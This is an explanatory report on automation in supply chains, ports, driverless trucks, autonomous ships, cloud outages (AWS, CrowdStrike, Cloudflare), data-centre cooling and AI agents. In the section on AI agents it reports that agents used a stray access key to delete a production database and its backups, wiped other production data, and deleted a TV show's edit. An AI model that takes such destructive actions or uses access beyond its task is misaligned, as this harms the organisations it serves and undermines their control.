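People choose the 95% target, the supplier and the price. The software can repeat the calculation every night for tens of thousands of products, and a buyer may look only at unusually large orders. Some retailers use a neural network to forecast sales from the weather, holidays and promotions, but a written formula can still turn that forecast into an order. Either way, the software relies on past data, so if the lamp appears in a popular video, the software will order too few until the forecast reflects the new demand.

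The table shows a typical division of the decisions on the lamp's journey, though companies differ.

| Decision | Who usually makes it |
|---|---|
| How many lamps will sell | Software |
| Which supplier to use, and at what price | People |
| When to reorder, and how many | Software, with people reviewing unusual orders |
| Which ship to book | People, often from options that software lists |
| Where the container goes on the ship | Software proposes a plan and a planner reviews it |
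| What course the ship takes | The ship's officers, with an autopilot holding the course |
| How to lift the container off the ship | A crane operator |
| Where the container waits in the port | Software at large terminals |
| Which truck collects it | Software proposes and a dispatcher reviews |
| How to drive the truck | A driver, except on a few routes |
| Which warehouse shelf holds the lamps | Software |
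| Which robot fetches the shelf | Software |

### Warehouse robots

Amazon entered warehouse robotics in 2012, when it bought Kiva Systems for $775 million, according to The Robot Report. Kiva's robots carried whole shelves to workers, so workers no longer had to walk the aisles to find each item. By mid-2025 Amazon had deployed a million robots across more than 300 facilities.

When a customer orders the lamp, software has to choose a robot to fetch it, and the nearest robot is not always the best choice. Suppose robot A is 10 metres from the lamp's shelf and 20 metres from another shelf that a worker needs. Robot B is 12 metres from the lamp's shelf and 60 metres from the other one. If A goes to the lamp's shelf and B to the other, they travel 70 metres in total. If they swap, they travel 32. The software therefore has to account for the whole fleet when it gives one robot a job.

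Planning routes is harder, because every robot is a moving obstacle to the others. One common method divides the floor into squares and reserves each square for one robot at a time. This prevents collisions but not traffic jams. A route that is clear now may be blocked in twenty seconds, so a planner works better if it can predict where the other robots will be.

Amazon trained DeepFleet, a group of neural networks, on the positions, goals and interactions of hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. *DeepFleet* (2025), a paper from Amazon Robotics, describes the four designs the company tried. One predicts each robot's next moves from its immediate neighbourhood, and another relates every robot to the layout of the floor. A third treats the warehouse as an image with several layers, much as a photo-recognition program would. The last represents the floor as a network of connected points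 and tracks how the robots' relationships change over time.

The paper compares how well the designs predict robot movements, not how much they speed up a warehouse. The main figure for speed comes from Amazon, which cited a 10% improvement in the fleet's travel time when it announced the model. Travel is only part of the time it takes to fill an order, so customers would see a smaller gain. But even a small percentage saved across a million robots is worth a lot of money.

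People set the rules, maintain the machines and step in when a robot breaks down or drops something, but they don't approve individual trips. If separate controls prevent collisions, a bad prediction from the neural network will mostly cause delays. That makes it much easier to remove people from decision-making in a warehouse than on a public road.

### Container terminals

The lamps' container passes through a port before it reaches the warehouse, and terminal software decides where in the yard to put it. Containers are stacked, so a crane has to move the upper ones to reach those below. If the lamps leave on Monday and the container above them leaves on Friday, the crane has to make an extra move. The software tries to avoid this by putting the containers that will leave first on top. It relies on estimates of when each truck, train or ship will collect its load, and can re-sort the stacks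 in quiet hours as those estimates change.

In an automated stacking yard, cranes on rails move containers without a driver on board. At many such terminals, an operator in a control room still uses cameras to guide a container onto a waiting truck, because the truck's driver may be close by.

Terminal software is much more common than automated cranes. At least one terminal at each of the ten largest US container ports uses software to plan, track or communicate container movements, according to GAO's *Port Infrastructure* (2024). But UCLA Labor Center (2023) found some automated cargo handling at only three of twelve terminals at Los Angeles and Long Beach, which together handle more than 30% of the country's containerised imports.

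CBS News calls three terminals at those ports "fully automated" because machines both stack the containers and move them across the ground. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD, also considered the quay cranes that load and unload ships, which no terminal had completely automated. It therefore concluded in 2021 that no fully automated container terminal existed anywhere, as Hansa's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021) reports.

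The Forum counted 53 terminals with some automation, which had about 4% of the world's container capacity. In late 2025 the International Transport Workers' Federation (2025), which represents dockworkers' unions, wrote that about 7% of container ports were highly automated. The two figures don't show how fast automation is growing, because the Forum measured capacity and the federation counted ports.

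The evidence that automation makes ports more productive is weak. The Forum found that automated terminals were no more productive than conventional ones, and that a port's size, location, specialisation and organisation mattered more, according to Freight News. It also found no compelling case that automation lowers handling costs or improves safety (WorldCargo News, *Port automation ‘not entirely convincing’, says report*). In the United States, some people GAO consulted thought automation made work safer and more efficient, but one port's automated equipment was slower than its conventional equipment. Some port directors and terminal operators told GAO they might need a decade or two to recover the cost, according to S&P Global.

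One likely reason for the disappointing results is that a terminal can handle containers only as fast as its slowest stage. If the quay crane unloads 30 containers an hour and the yard can already store 40 an hour, automating the yard to store 50 an hour won't let the ship leave any sooner. Automation may still save on wages or fit more containers into the same space, which matters to a port with no room to expand.

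### The dockworkers' contract

Automation was one of the main disputes in the 2024 contract talks for US ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts. The International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, wanted to remove any wording that allowed automation. The employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, wanted to keep the automation that earlier contracts allowed and set up a process for considering further automation with the union, according to S&P Global. The union struck for three days in October 2024, and the two sides agreed on automation the following January.

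The six-year contract that dockworkers ratified in early 2025 bans fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning those that work without human interaction. Employers can introduce partly automated equipment only after agreeing with the union on staffing and job protections.

The boundary between the two is debatable. A yard crane might stack containers by itself all night and need a person only to guide the last few feet of a lift onto a truck. That crane has human interaction, though software makes nearly all its decisions. The contract mainly protects jobs, and an employer could keep the agreed number of workers while software decided where every container went.

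The fullest statement of the employers' case comes from the West Coast, which has a different union and contract. In a study for the port employers there, Nacht and Henry (2022) argued that automation lets ports handle more cargo, which creates work on the docks and throughout the supply chain. They warned that without automation, shippers would send their cargo to other ports and the jobs would go with it. According to the employers' evidence that APM Research Lab reviewed, automated terminals had increased their share of cargo and processed containers twice as fast.

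The West Coast union's Frank Ponce de Leon called the study a "self-serving document" and the productivity gains a "shell game" that took work from other terminals, according to gCaptain's *West Coast port employers laud automation ahead of labor talks*. A union-funded study by the research group Economic Roundtable also attributed the extra cargo to diversion from other terminals and to the automated terminals' larger sites. According to SupplyChainBrain, that study estimated that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5% of roughly 13,000 jobs, which works out to about 650.

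Both sides could be right about the cargo, because a terminal can handle more after automating while the port as a whole handles no more than before. To support their argument, the employers need evidence that automated ports win cargo from rival ports, and figures for individual terminals can't provide it. The Forum's international comparison provides little support for the employers' case on productivity, but it doesn't show how many jobs automation has eliminated in California.

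Public policy can also push ports toward automation unintentionally. Caltrans, California's transport department, warns that tight deadlines for replacing diesel equipment with electric machines may lead operators to automate at the same time, before they have reached agreements with their workers. It found that successful projects included early consultation with workers, retraining and enforceable protections during the change. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* gives similar advice and also recommends that ports assess each project's costs and benefits more carefully.

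### Driverless trucks

People drive nearly all long-distance trucks in the United States. The best-known exceptions are in Texas, where Aurora Innovation began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. That autumn it added a route of about 600 miles from Fort Worth to El Paso, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora expands driverless routes to El Paso*. At 60 miles an hour the trip takes ten hours, close to the eleven that US rules generally allow a driver before a long rest, but a driverless truck can start the return trip without that rest.

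Trucking Dive reports that Aurora had only five driverless trucks in regular service at the time. Its trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026, and the carrier Hirschbach had agreed to buy 500 Aurora-equipped vehicles, according to Paxton's *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (2026). Aurora launched its second-generation truck in July. The manufacturer, Roush, aims to reach a production rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026).

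Some of Aurora's "driverless" trucks have carried a human observer. The truck maker Paccar asked for one because it was concerned about prototype parts, and Aurora planned its second-generation trucks partly so that they could run without one. Software drove the trucks in either case, so "driverless" was accurate, but it could easily mislead people into thinking the cab was empty.

Human assistants may also help remotely, typically when a vehicle encounters something it can't interpret, such as an unusual road closure. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies, including Aurora, how often this happened. None disclosed it, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Office of Senator Edward Markey (2026) reported that the companies' answers also showed large differences in staff qualifications and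 response times.

The robotaxi company Waymo says it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, so nobody is watching each car continuously. The ratio doesn't show how many decisions people make, because an assistant might receive two requests an hour or fifty. The frequency of requests would be especially useful to know for trucks, because a truck that stops on a motorway to wait for an answer is a hazard.

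In its *AUR Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) in October, Aurora told investors it had a "perfect driverless safety record". It had driven just over 100,000 miles without a driver by then, too few to show much about its crash rate. A standard statistical rule says that after *n* miles without a crash, the highest plausible crash rate is about 3 ÷ *n*, with 95% confidence. For 100,000 miles, that is one crash every 33,000 miles. Even 440,000 crash-free miles would only lower the limit to about one crash every 147,000 miles.

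Fatal crashes are far rarer, with large trucks in the United States involved in somewhat fewer than two per 100 million miles. By the same rule, Aurora's trucks would have to drive more than 150 million miles without a fatal crash to show that their rate is lower. That is over 300 times the distance they had covered by June 2026. Until then, evidence of their safety has to come mainly from simulations, test-track trials and less serious incidents.

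Kodiak, a competitor, started outside the long-distance motorway market. By late 2025 the oilfield supplier Atlas Energy Solutions had ten of Kodiak's driverless trucks in operation, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. In September 2026 Kodiak said it had completed 93% of its safety case for long-distance driving and planned to start commercial service by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. The 93% measures how much of that work the company has finished, not the probability of a crash.

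In August 2026, the two companies also received California's first permits to test autonomous trucks. Days earlier, the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, had sued to repeal the state's new rules, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026).

Chinese developers have put more effort into convoys. Pony.ai, for example, has tested groups of trucks in which a person drives the first and software steers the ones behind. The lead driver makes the harder judgements about traffic and the route, so the following trucks need to handle fewer situations alone. China also uses driverless trucks on closed sites. In May 2025 the state-owned power company Huaneng deployed 100 electric ones at an open-pit coal mine in Inner Mongolia. These sites have no ordinary traffic, so success there is weak evidence of safety on a public motorway.

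### Ships with no one on board

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has described ship autonomy in four degrees since it began reviewing its rules in 2018.

| Degree | Who controls the ship |
|---|---|
| 1 | A crew on board, with some automated functions |
| 2 | People elsewhere, with a crew on board who can take over |
| 3 | People elsewhere, with no crew on board |
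| 4 | The ship's own systems, which make decisions and act on them |

A ship may fit several degrees of autonomy on a single voyage. It might cross the open sea under software control and enter a harbour under remote control, with a crew handling the engines throughout. IMO's new code for autonomous ships classifies individual functions rather than the whole ship. Its definition of a "control action" covers much the same four stages as the 2000 model by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens. The code applies when autonomous or remote technology supplements or replaces work that the crew would otherwise do. More automation, such as a good autopilot, doesn't by itself bring an ordinary ship under the code.

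IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026) and is voluntary for now. IMO plans to learn from its use, adopt a binding version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032 (IMO, *New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Few ships now operate remotely or without a crew, so IMO has time to change the rules before many owners depend on them.

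Under the text in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), a human master is responsible for every ship at all times, whatever is steering it. The master may work from a control centre on land, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one may be in charge at a time. Before a handover, the operator should give the incoming master enough time to understand the ship and its situation.

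Software may draw up the voyage plan, but the master has to approve it and any later change, which puts a person in the loop for the route. Software may then follow the plan and avoid other ships by itself, with the master able to intervene, which puts the person on the loop for steering. The override should be simple and take effect immediately. It should also work independently of the navigation software, so that a fault that disables the software doesn't disable the override too.

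People on the loop have more time to intervene at sea than in many automated systems. A ship travelling at 15 knots takes four minutes to cover a nautical mile, whereas Japan's earthquake warnings go out within seconds. But under the code, crew and remote operators are expected to be "always" able and prepared to take over from the software without risk to the task, which is hard after watching a screen for six uneventful hours.

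The code also covers times when no one can intervene. A ship should enter a "fallback state" if it can no longer operate within the conditions its designers planned for, or if it loses communication after a security incident. The designers should define and test this state in advance, and it should avoid harm to people, other ships and the sea until normal operation resumes. A ship may need several fallback states, because stopping may be safe in open water but dangerous in a busy channel. Operators should keep logs for at least 30 days, with enough detail to reconstruct the software's decisions.

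### Marks & Spencer goes back to pen and paper

In April 2025 a cyberattack forced the British retailer Marks & Spencer (M&S) to work without much of its automation. The attackers got in through a supplier and used ransomware, software that locks a victim's data so that attackers can demand payment. M&S took no online orders for six weeks from 25 April (Logistics Matters, *M&S tallies cost of cyber attack at £131 million*, 2026). It also switched off its automated stock systems. Staff used pen and paper to move huge quantities of food, drink and clothing (Reuters, *M&S' $400 million cyberattack upheaval to linger into July*, 2025). At one point they were checking fridge temperatures by hand (Butler and Milmo, *Hack fallout Every day costs chain millions in lost sales*, 2025).

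The fallback kept the shops open, but people could not match the software's level of detail. For example, a chain with 1,000 shops and 5,000 food products would have to choose five million quantities for each delivery, based on what each shop has left, what it is likely to sell and how soon the food will spoil. Without software, staff have to use rough rules, such as sending each shop what it received the previous Friday, so some shops run out while others throw food away.

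M&S customers found bare shelves, yet the company also wrote off and marked down much more food, which it attributed to allocating stock by hand, according to Computer Weekly's *M&S profits tumble after cyber attack*. Manual work also raised its logistics costs, according to S&P Global's *Retailers' cyber attack recovery is slowed by logistical scale and complexity* (2025).

The published totals for the cyber attack on M&S measure different things. In May 2025, M&S expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. By November, it expected direct costs of about £136 million, covering only the immediate response, system recovery, and specialist legal and professional help (Taaffe-Maguire, 2025, *M&S reveals cost of cyber attack as profit almost wiped out*). The final figure for direct costs was £131 million, and insurers paid £100 million. These costs excluded lost sales and spoiled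 food. Statutory pre-tax profit for the half-year to September fell from £391.9 million to £3.4 million. For the full year, adjusted profit fell by 23.8% to £671.4 million.

Most of these figures combine the cost of working by hand with the cost of closing the website. The food business gives a better idea of the cost of manual work alone, because the online losses were mainly in clothing and homeware. Food sales rose by 7% to £9.7 billion in the year to March 2026, but food profit fell by 9% because of extra waste in the first half, according to City AM's *M&S profit slumps in fallout from cyber attack*. A few months of manual allocation therefore probably reduced profit for the whole year, although M&S was also cutting some food prices, so waste may not account for the entire fall.

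M&S has since bought a fully automated fashion distribution site in Lichfield. In 2025, shop workers could keep food moving using pen and paper because they were already in the shops and could reach the shelves. A highly automated warehouse may have far fewer workers, and they may not be able to reach the stock safely without the machines.

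## Computing networks that configure and repair themselves

Marks & Spencer could keep its food moving with pen and paper, but nobody can run a large cloud service that way. Cloud companies rent out computing power from data centres full of servers, and with so many servers, something is always broken. If a company has 100,000 servers and each one fails, on average, once every three years, about 91 will fail every day, or one every 16 minutes. Each time, someone or something has to notice the failure, move the work to a healthy machine and redirect the traffic.

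*The Evolution of Automation at Google*, a chapter of the company's handbook on running large services, describes how its advertising business automated database switches. Engineers needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch the main copy of a database to another machine. In 2008 the team tried running its databases on Borg, the software that assigns work to Google's machines, which often moves a task once or twice a week. Two manual switches a week could put a database out of service for up to three hours, or nearly 2% of the time. The team needed each switch to take less than 30 seconds, which no person could manage. In 2009 it finished a program that met this target 95% of the time, and the time engineers spent on routine work fell by 95%.

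Google's account describes rule-based automation of this kind, with no neural networks. It reports that thousands of machines enter service, fail or go for repair every day without any effort from the engineers responsible for reliability. But according to the same account, people who rarely do a job by hand get worse at it, and eventually the manual method may no longer exist.

### Desired state and actual state

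The control plane is the software that configures and repairs a computing network, and the data plane is the part that handles the network's traffic. *Control planes and data planes*, by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services, gives the example of launching a virtual server. The control plane finds a physical machine with room, connects the new server to the network, attaches storage, creates credentials and adds security rules. Once the server is running, it belongs to the data plane.

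Many companies manage their programs with Kubernetes, an open-source system that works much like the thermostat described earlier. Kubernetes' *Controllers* makes the same comparison. An operator writes down the desired state, such as five running copies of a shop's checkout program, and a small program called a controller repeatedly compares it with the actual state. If a machine dies and only four copies remain, the controller requests a fifth. Another component picks a machine for the new copy, and software on that machine starts it.

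Kubernetes has many such controllers, each responsible for one kind of thing, and one controller may measure the changes that another makes. A large system may never reach a stable state. According to the documentation, this is normal as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

People set the goal, and controllers make nearly all the individual repairs without human involvement. This saves a lot of work, but a controller will carry out a mistaken instruction just as promptly. If an operator means to request 10 copies of the checkout program but types 0, Kubernetes will shut down every copy.

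Control planes are more complicated than data planes and fail more often. AWS therefore tries to keep systems running on their last known settings when the control plane stops working, as its paper *Static stability* describes. For example, a customer might be unable to start a new server for an hour while existing ones keep running.

### How AWS lost an address

A control plane fault in northern Virginia disrupted AWS services for about fourteen and a half hours, starting late on 19 October 2025. It interrupted Amazon's video and music streaming and made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours, according to Heise's *AWS Outage*. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to two automatic processes that interfered with each other.

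DynamoDB is a database service that many customers and other AWS services rely on. To reach it, a program looks up its name in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address directory, and receives the numeric addresses of machines called load balancers, which share out the requests. AWS has to update its DNS records constantly as machines fail and new ones are added. A service like DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of these records, far too many for people to maintain.

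AWS split the job between two kinds of program. The DNS Planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan, which lists the machines to use and how much traffic each should get. A DNS Enactor then applies the plan, one address at a time. Three Enactors work independently in separate locations, so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks that the plan is newer than the last one applied, but it does not check again while applying it.

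Suppose, with invented plan numbers, that the first Enactor picks up plan 100, confirms that it is newer than plan 99 and starts applying it, but unusual delays hold it up at several addresses. Meanwhile, the Planner writes dozens more plans, and a second Enactor quickly applies plan 140 everywhere. The first Enactor then reaches DynamoDB's main address. Its earlier check is now out of date, so it replaces plan 140 with plan 100. At the same time, the second Enactor is deleting plans much older than 140, including plan 100, which is now in use. That deletion removes all of DynamoDB's numeric addresses for the region from the record.

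This was a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish, and it occurred even though each Enactor had followed its rules. The deletion left the system in an inconsistent state that prevented every Enactor from applying later plans. Running three Enactors protected AWS against losing one, but all three had the same weakness, so people had to repair the record by hand.

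Engineers took 50 minutes to trace the problem to the DNS record. They also had to repair some of the internal tools they needed before they could continue. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, a little over two and a half hours after the failure began.

By then the fault had caused others. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a kind of lease on each one, which it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the leases gradually ran out. Virtual servers that were already running stayed healthy, as AWS had intended, but customers couldn't start new ones. When DynamoDB came back, the system tried to renew a huge number of leases at once. Attempts timed out before the system could complete them and went back into the queue, so it stopped making progress. AWS had no established procedure for this. Its engineers tried several remedies,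 and at 4:14 a.m. they started limiting new work and restarting some of the management machines to empty the queues.

New servers could start again by 5:28 a.m., but many had no working network connection because the software that sends out network settings also had a backlog. Another automatic process tests load balancers and the servers behind them, and takes failing ones out of service. It tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, so sound equipment alternately failed and passed its tests. This switching slowed the tests, and the delays caused the software to remove still more working capacity. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal, which brought the healthy equipment back into use. They turned it on again that afternoon.

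A smaller failure kept customers from opening AWS support cases during the outage. AWS had designed its support site to bypass an account-checking system if that system stopped responding, but the system returned incorrect responses instead, so the site never used the bypass.

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also planned to limit how much capacity a load balancer could lose when health tests failed. In its report, AWS was unusually candid about how the failures were connected, but it didn't explain why the first Enactor was so slow that night.

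### CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

CrowdStrike, an American security company, had caused a larger failure on 19 July 2024. Its software runs deep inside Windows to look for signs of an attack, and the company regularly sends it updates with new patterns to look for. One of these updates made more than 8 million Windows systems crash and restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

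CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a miscount. The definition for one type of pattern listed 21 pieces of information, but the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. Nobody noticed for months because the early patterns accepted any value for the 21st, so the software never had to read it. The July update contained a pattern that required a particular value for the 21st. An automatic validator approved it on the assumption that all 21 would be present. The software then tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

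CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Over those 78 minutes, the update reached the affected machines at an average rate of more than 100,000 a minute. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not fix those already crashing. The company had been releasing new versions of the software itself in stages, first to its own staff and then to early adopters, but it did not stage these quick updates.

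Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, had a similar failure on 18 November 2025. It uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model needs a file listing the traits to consider, which software generates every few minutes and sends to the whole network. According to Cloudflare (2025), a change to database permissions made the software list many traits more than once. The program that handles web traffic normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200, so it crashed when it received a longer list. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, reported that the outage affected X, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others.

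The automation also made the fault harder to diagnose. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so the file that the software produced every five minutes could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing. Cloudflare's engineers suspected an attack, especially when the company's status page, which another provider hosts, happened to go down too. They needed about three hours to stop the bad files, insert an old one by hand and restore most traffic.

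In all three failures, an automatic change passed the system's checks and took effect before anyone could examine it. The AWS plan was newer than its predecessor when the Enactor checked, CrowdStrike's update matched its definition, and Cloudflare's software accepted a file because it came from the company's own database. Cloudflare and CrowdStrike each copied a bad file to machines around the world, whereas AWS lost one record in one region and the failure spread through the services that depended on that record.

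If CrowdStrike had staged the release, sending the update to 1% of the affected machines first and waiting for problems, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. But while the company waits, the other 99% of machines lack protection against whatever new attack the update describes. Cloudflare also argues that its file has to go out quickly because attackers keep changing tactics.

CrowdStrike has since started releasing these updates in stages and letting customers choose when to receive them. Cloudflare planned to check its own files as strictly as it checks customers' input and to add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once. None of the three companies proposed having a person approve every change, which would defeat the purpose of the automation.

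Neural networks did not cause any of these failures. CrowdStrike's faulty update contained hand-written patterns, separate from the AI in the same product. Cloudflare's file was meant for a machine-learning model, but the crash happened because the file exceeded an ordinary size limit.

### Neural networks that run the cooling

Google's AI company, DeepMind, began by using neural networks to advise the people who operate data-centre cooling. Computers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and removing it takes pumps, chillers and cooling towers that affect one another and respond differently as the weather changes. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes networks trained on past readings from thousands of sensors. One group predicted how efficiently the building would use energy. Two others predicted temperature and pressure over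 the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending settings that would push the building past its operating limits. Operators reviewed the recommendations and made the changes themselves, which corresponds to level 4 on Sheridan's scale.

The 40% in the title refers only to cooling. Evans and Gao equate it with a 15% cut in overhead, which is all the electricity a data centre uses beyond what its computers need. In a building that draws 112 units of electricity for every 100 its computers use, a 15% cut in overhead would save 1.8 units, or about 1.6% of the total, which is still a lot of electricity for a company of Google's size.

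Critics also objected that nobody outside the company could reproduce the 40% result, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026). The paper presents a later figure from Google's data centres, a 17.9% reduction in cost, as more credible. The system that achieved this reduction used model predictive control, which calculates the best series of actions over a short period and recalculates as new readings arrive.

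By 2018 DeepMind's system was controlling data centre cooling equipment directly. The operators had asked for this, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). They had learned from the system's recommendations, for example, to spread the cooling load across more machines, but carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

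In the new arrangement, the AI reads the sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of many combinations of settings and discards those whose predicted effects are too uncertain. From the rest, it selects the settings that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system checks the instructions against a separate set of limits before carrying them out. If the AI breaks a limit or an operator takes over, control passes smoothly to the conventional rules that ran the cooling before.

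People moved from approving each action to supervising a system that acts on its own, slowly enough that they have some chance of stepping in. DeepMind also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than it might have used, giving up some savings for safety. Gamble and Gao report an average energy saving of about 30% compared with performance before AI control, up from 12% when direct control began nine months earlier. The system surprised operators by making colder water than usual in winter, when doing so took little energy.

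Direct control by learned systems has spread more slowly than that early success might suggest. *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) describes deep reinforcement learning as still in its early stages in full-scale data centres. In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions earn the most reward, here mainly for saving energy. One trial at a data centre in the tropics saved 5.5% when the building was partly loaded and 3% when it was full. People sometimes cite DeepMind's system as another example, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) excludes it for lack of a public primary source confirming the method.

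Research on these controllers supports DeepMind's decision to put separate checks around the network. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) describes a controller that first learned to imitate existing practice, while other software corrected its unsafe choices before they took effect. This controller overheated the equipment far less often than controllers trained to avoid overheating only through changes to their rewards.

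### AI agents with access to live systems

A Kubernetes controller can only make the kinds of repair that a developer has written into it, whereas an AI agent can choose an action that nobody planned. *The Kubernetes Control Loop Changed the Question* (Fussell, 2026) identifies this as the main difference between the two. In 2026, software teams use agents to write and test code, alter databases, search error logs and sometimes repair running services. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) proposes going further, with agents that coordinate a data centre's computing, network and energy use and test each action in a simulation before carrying it out.

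How much harm an agent can do depends mostly on its permissions. A team can let it read logs but change nothing, require a person to approve each command, or let it work unattended. The team can also confine the agent to a test copy of the system, where mistakes don't matter, and keep it out of the "production" system that customers use. These limits work only if they also cover any passwords and access keys the agent might find, because a database will usually carry out a command that comes with a valid key, whether a person or an agent sent it. Companies seldom publish the permissions they grant, and much of the public evidence comes from accidents.

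In April 2026 an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026). *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agent, which was running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus, was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database and then the backups.

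In July a newer model, Claude Opus 5, destroyed a developer's production database after mistaking it for the test one. The Russian security site SecurityLab (2026) reports that the agent had unrestricted permissions and that backups restored only part of the data. In October an agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a season of a Swedish reality competition (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). The agent was working unsupervised with access to the production server, a few weeks before the show's release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

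In the April and July cases, the agent produced a message accepting blame. Such a message can help an engineer work out what happened, but the logs of the agent's commands are better evidence, because the message is more text from the same model. Customers also can't learn from the message why a company gave the agent so much access.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, collects 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells products that guard against such damage. The count can't show how often these accidents happen without the number of tasks that agents completed safely, but it does show that the three cases above are not isolated.

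Hand-written software has failed in very similar ways. Google once configured a large storage system to leave the first disk in each machine unused. A year later, another program treated an unused first disk as a sign that a machine held no data and wiped the whole system at once. Google still had other live copies. Like Claude Opus 5 in July, the program was wrong about what it was about to erase and had permission to erase it. Tighter permissions and backups the software can't reach would guard against both failures.

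It is harder to find an older parallel for the PocketOS case. Google's engineers could find the bad assumption in their program and correct it permanently. No one had written an instruction telling the Cursor agent to pick up a stray key and use it on the production database, so there was no such instruction to correct. A tester would have had to anticipate that possibility, along with many others. DeepMind's cooling system also relies on neural networks, but unlike an agent with an unrestricted key, it can only adjust cooling equipment, within limits that other software enforces.

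### The outages of November 2026

AI can also contribute to an outage in a system it doesn't operate. On 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the country, and planes waited at their gates for more than four hours. Microsoft's email service was down for most of the same day. Seven organisations had major outages within five days, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), and many people suspected an attack.

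Both the FAA and Microsoft said they had found no sign of one, and Microsoft added that AI agents had played no part in its outage. Woodruff recounts that the company traced the outage to a fix it had made in July to the servers that stand in front of its online services. The fix contained a bug that made those servers lock up under a certain kind of load. That load did not occur for more than three months, so a staged release over a few days would probably have missed the bug.

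*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency blamed other outages on rushed repairs to security flaws that AI had found. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) also reports that some of these patches caused system failures. AI tools can now find flaws faster than many organisations can safely repair them, so these organisations must choose between leaving a known flaw open to attack and rushing a patch that could bring down the system. The outages were probably unconnected, according to *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026).

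Code written by AI may also cause trouble. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a report in which four in five organisations had suffered outages because of it. That figure counts organisations with at least one such outage, so it doesn't show that AI's code fails more often than people's. AI now writes so much code that most large organisations would eventually have an outage from it even if it were as reliable as the code it replaced.

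*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) attributes the largest cloud failures of that year mainly to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. These causes are familiar, though AI may have written some of the faulty code. Accidents involving AI agents have mostly hurt the organisation that gave the agent access, while a bad change at a cloud provider can stop thousands of organisations at once.

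## Systems that act faster than people can

In October 2025, AWS's engineers took 50 minutes to trace a missing address record. An electricity grid that loses a large power station may have less than two seconds before it has to start cutting off customers. A trading program can send thousands of orders in that time, so nobody can approve these decisions one by one. Satellite operators usually have hours to avoid a collision, but SpaceX's Starlink satellites now make so many avoidance manoeuvres that approving each one is also impractical. People control all these systems mainly by setting limits beforehand.

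### How a grid keeps its frequency

Electricity grids use alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 hertz, or Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. The large generators in power stations spin in step with this frequency. When customers use more power than the stations produce, the extra energy comes from the spinning generators, which slow down, and the frequency falls. When customers use less, the frequency rises. If it moves too far, generators disconnect to protect themselves, which can turn a shortage into a blackout.

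Heavy machines resist changes in speed, and this inertia gives other equipment time to respond. Solar panels and batteries have no such machines, so they help in this way only if their electronics imitate inertia. Immediately after a disturbance, the frequency changes at this rate:

df/dt = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S)

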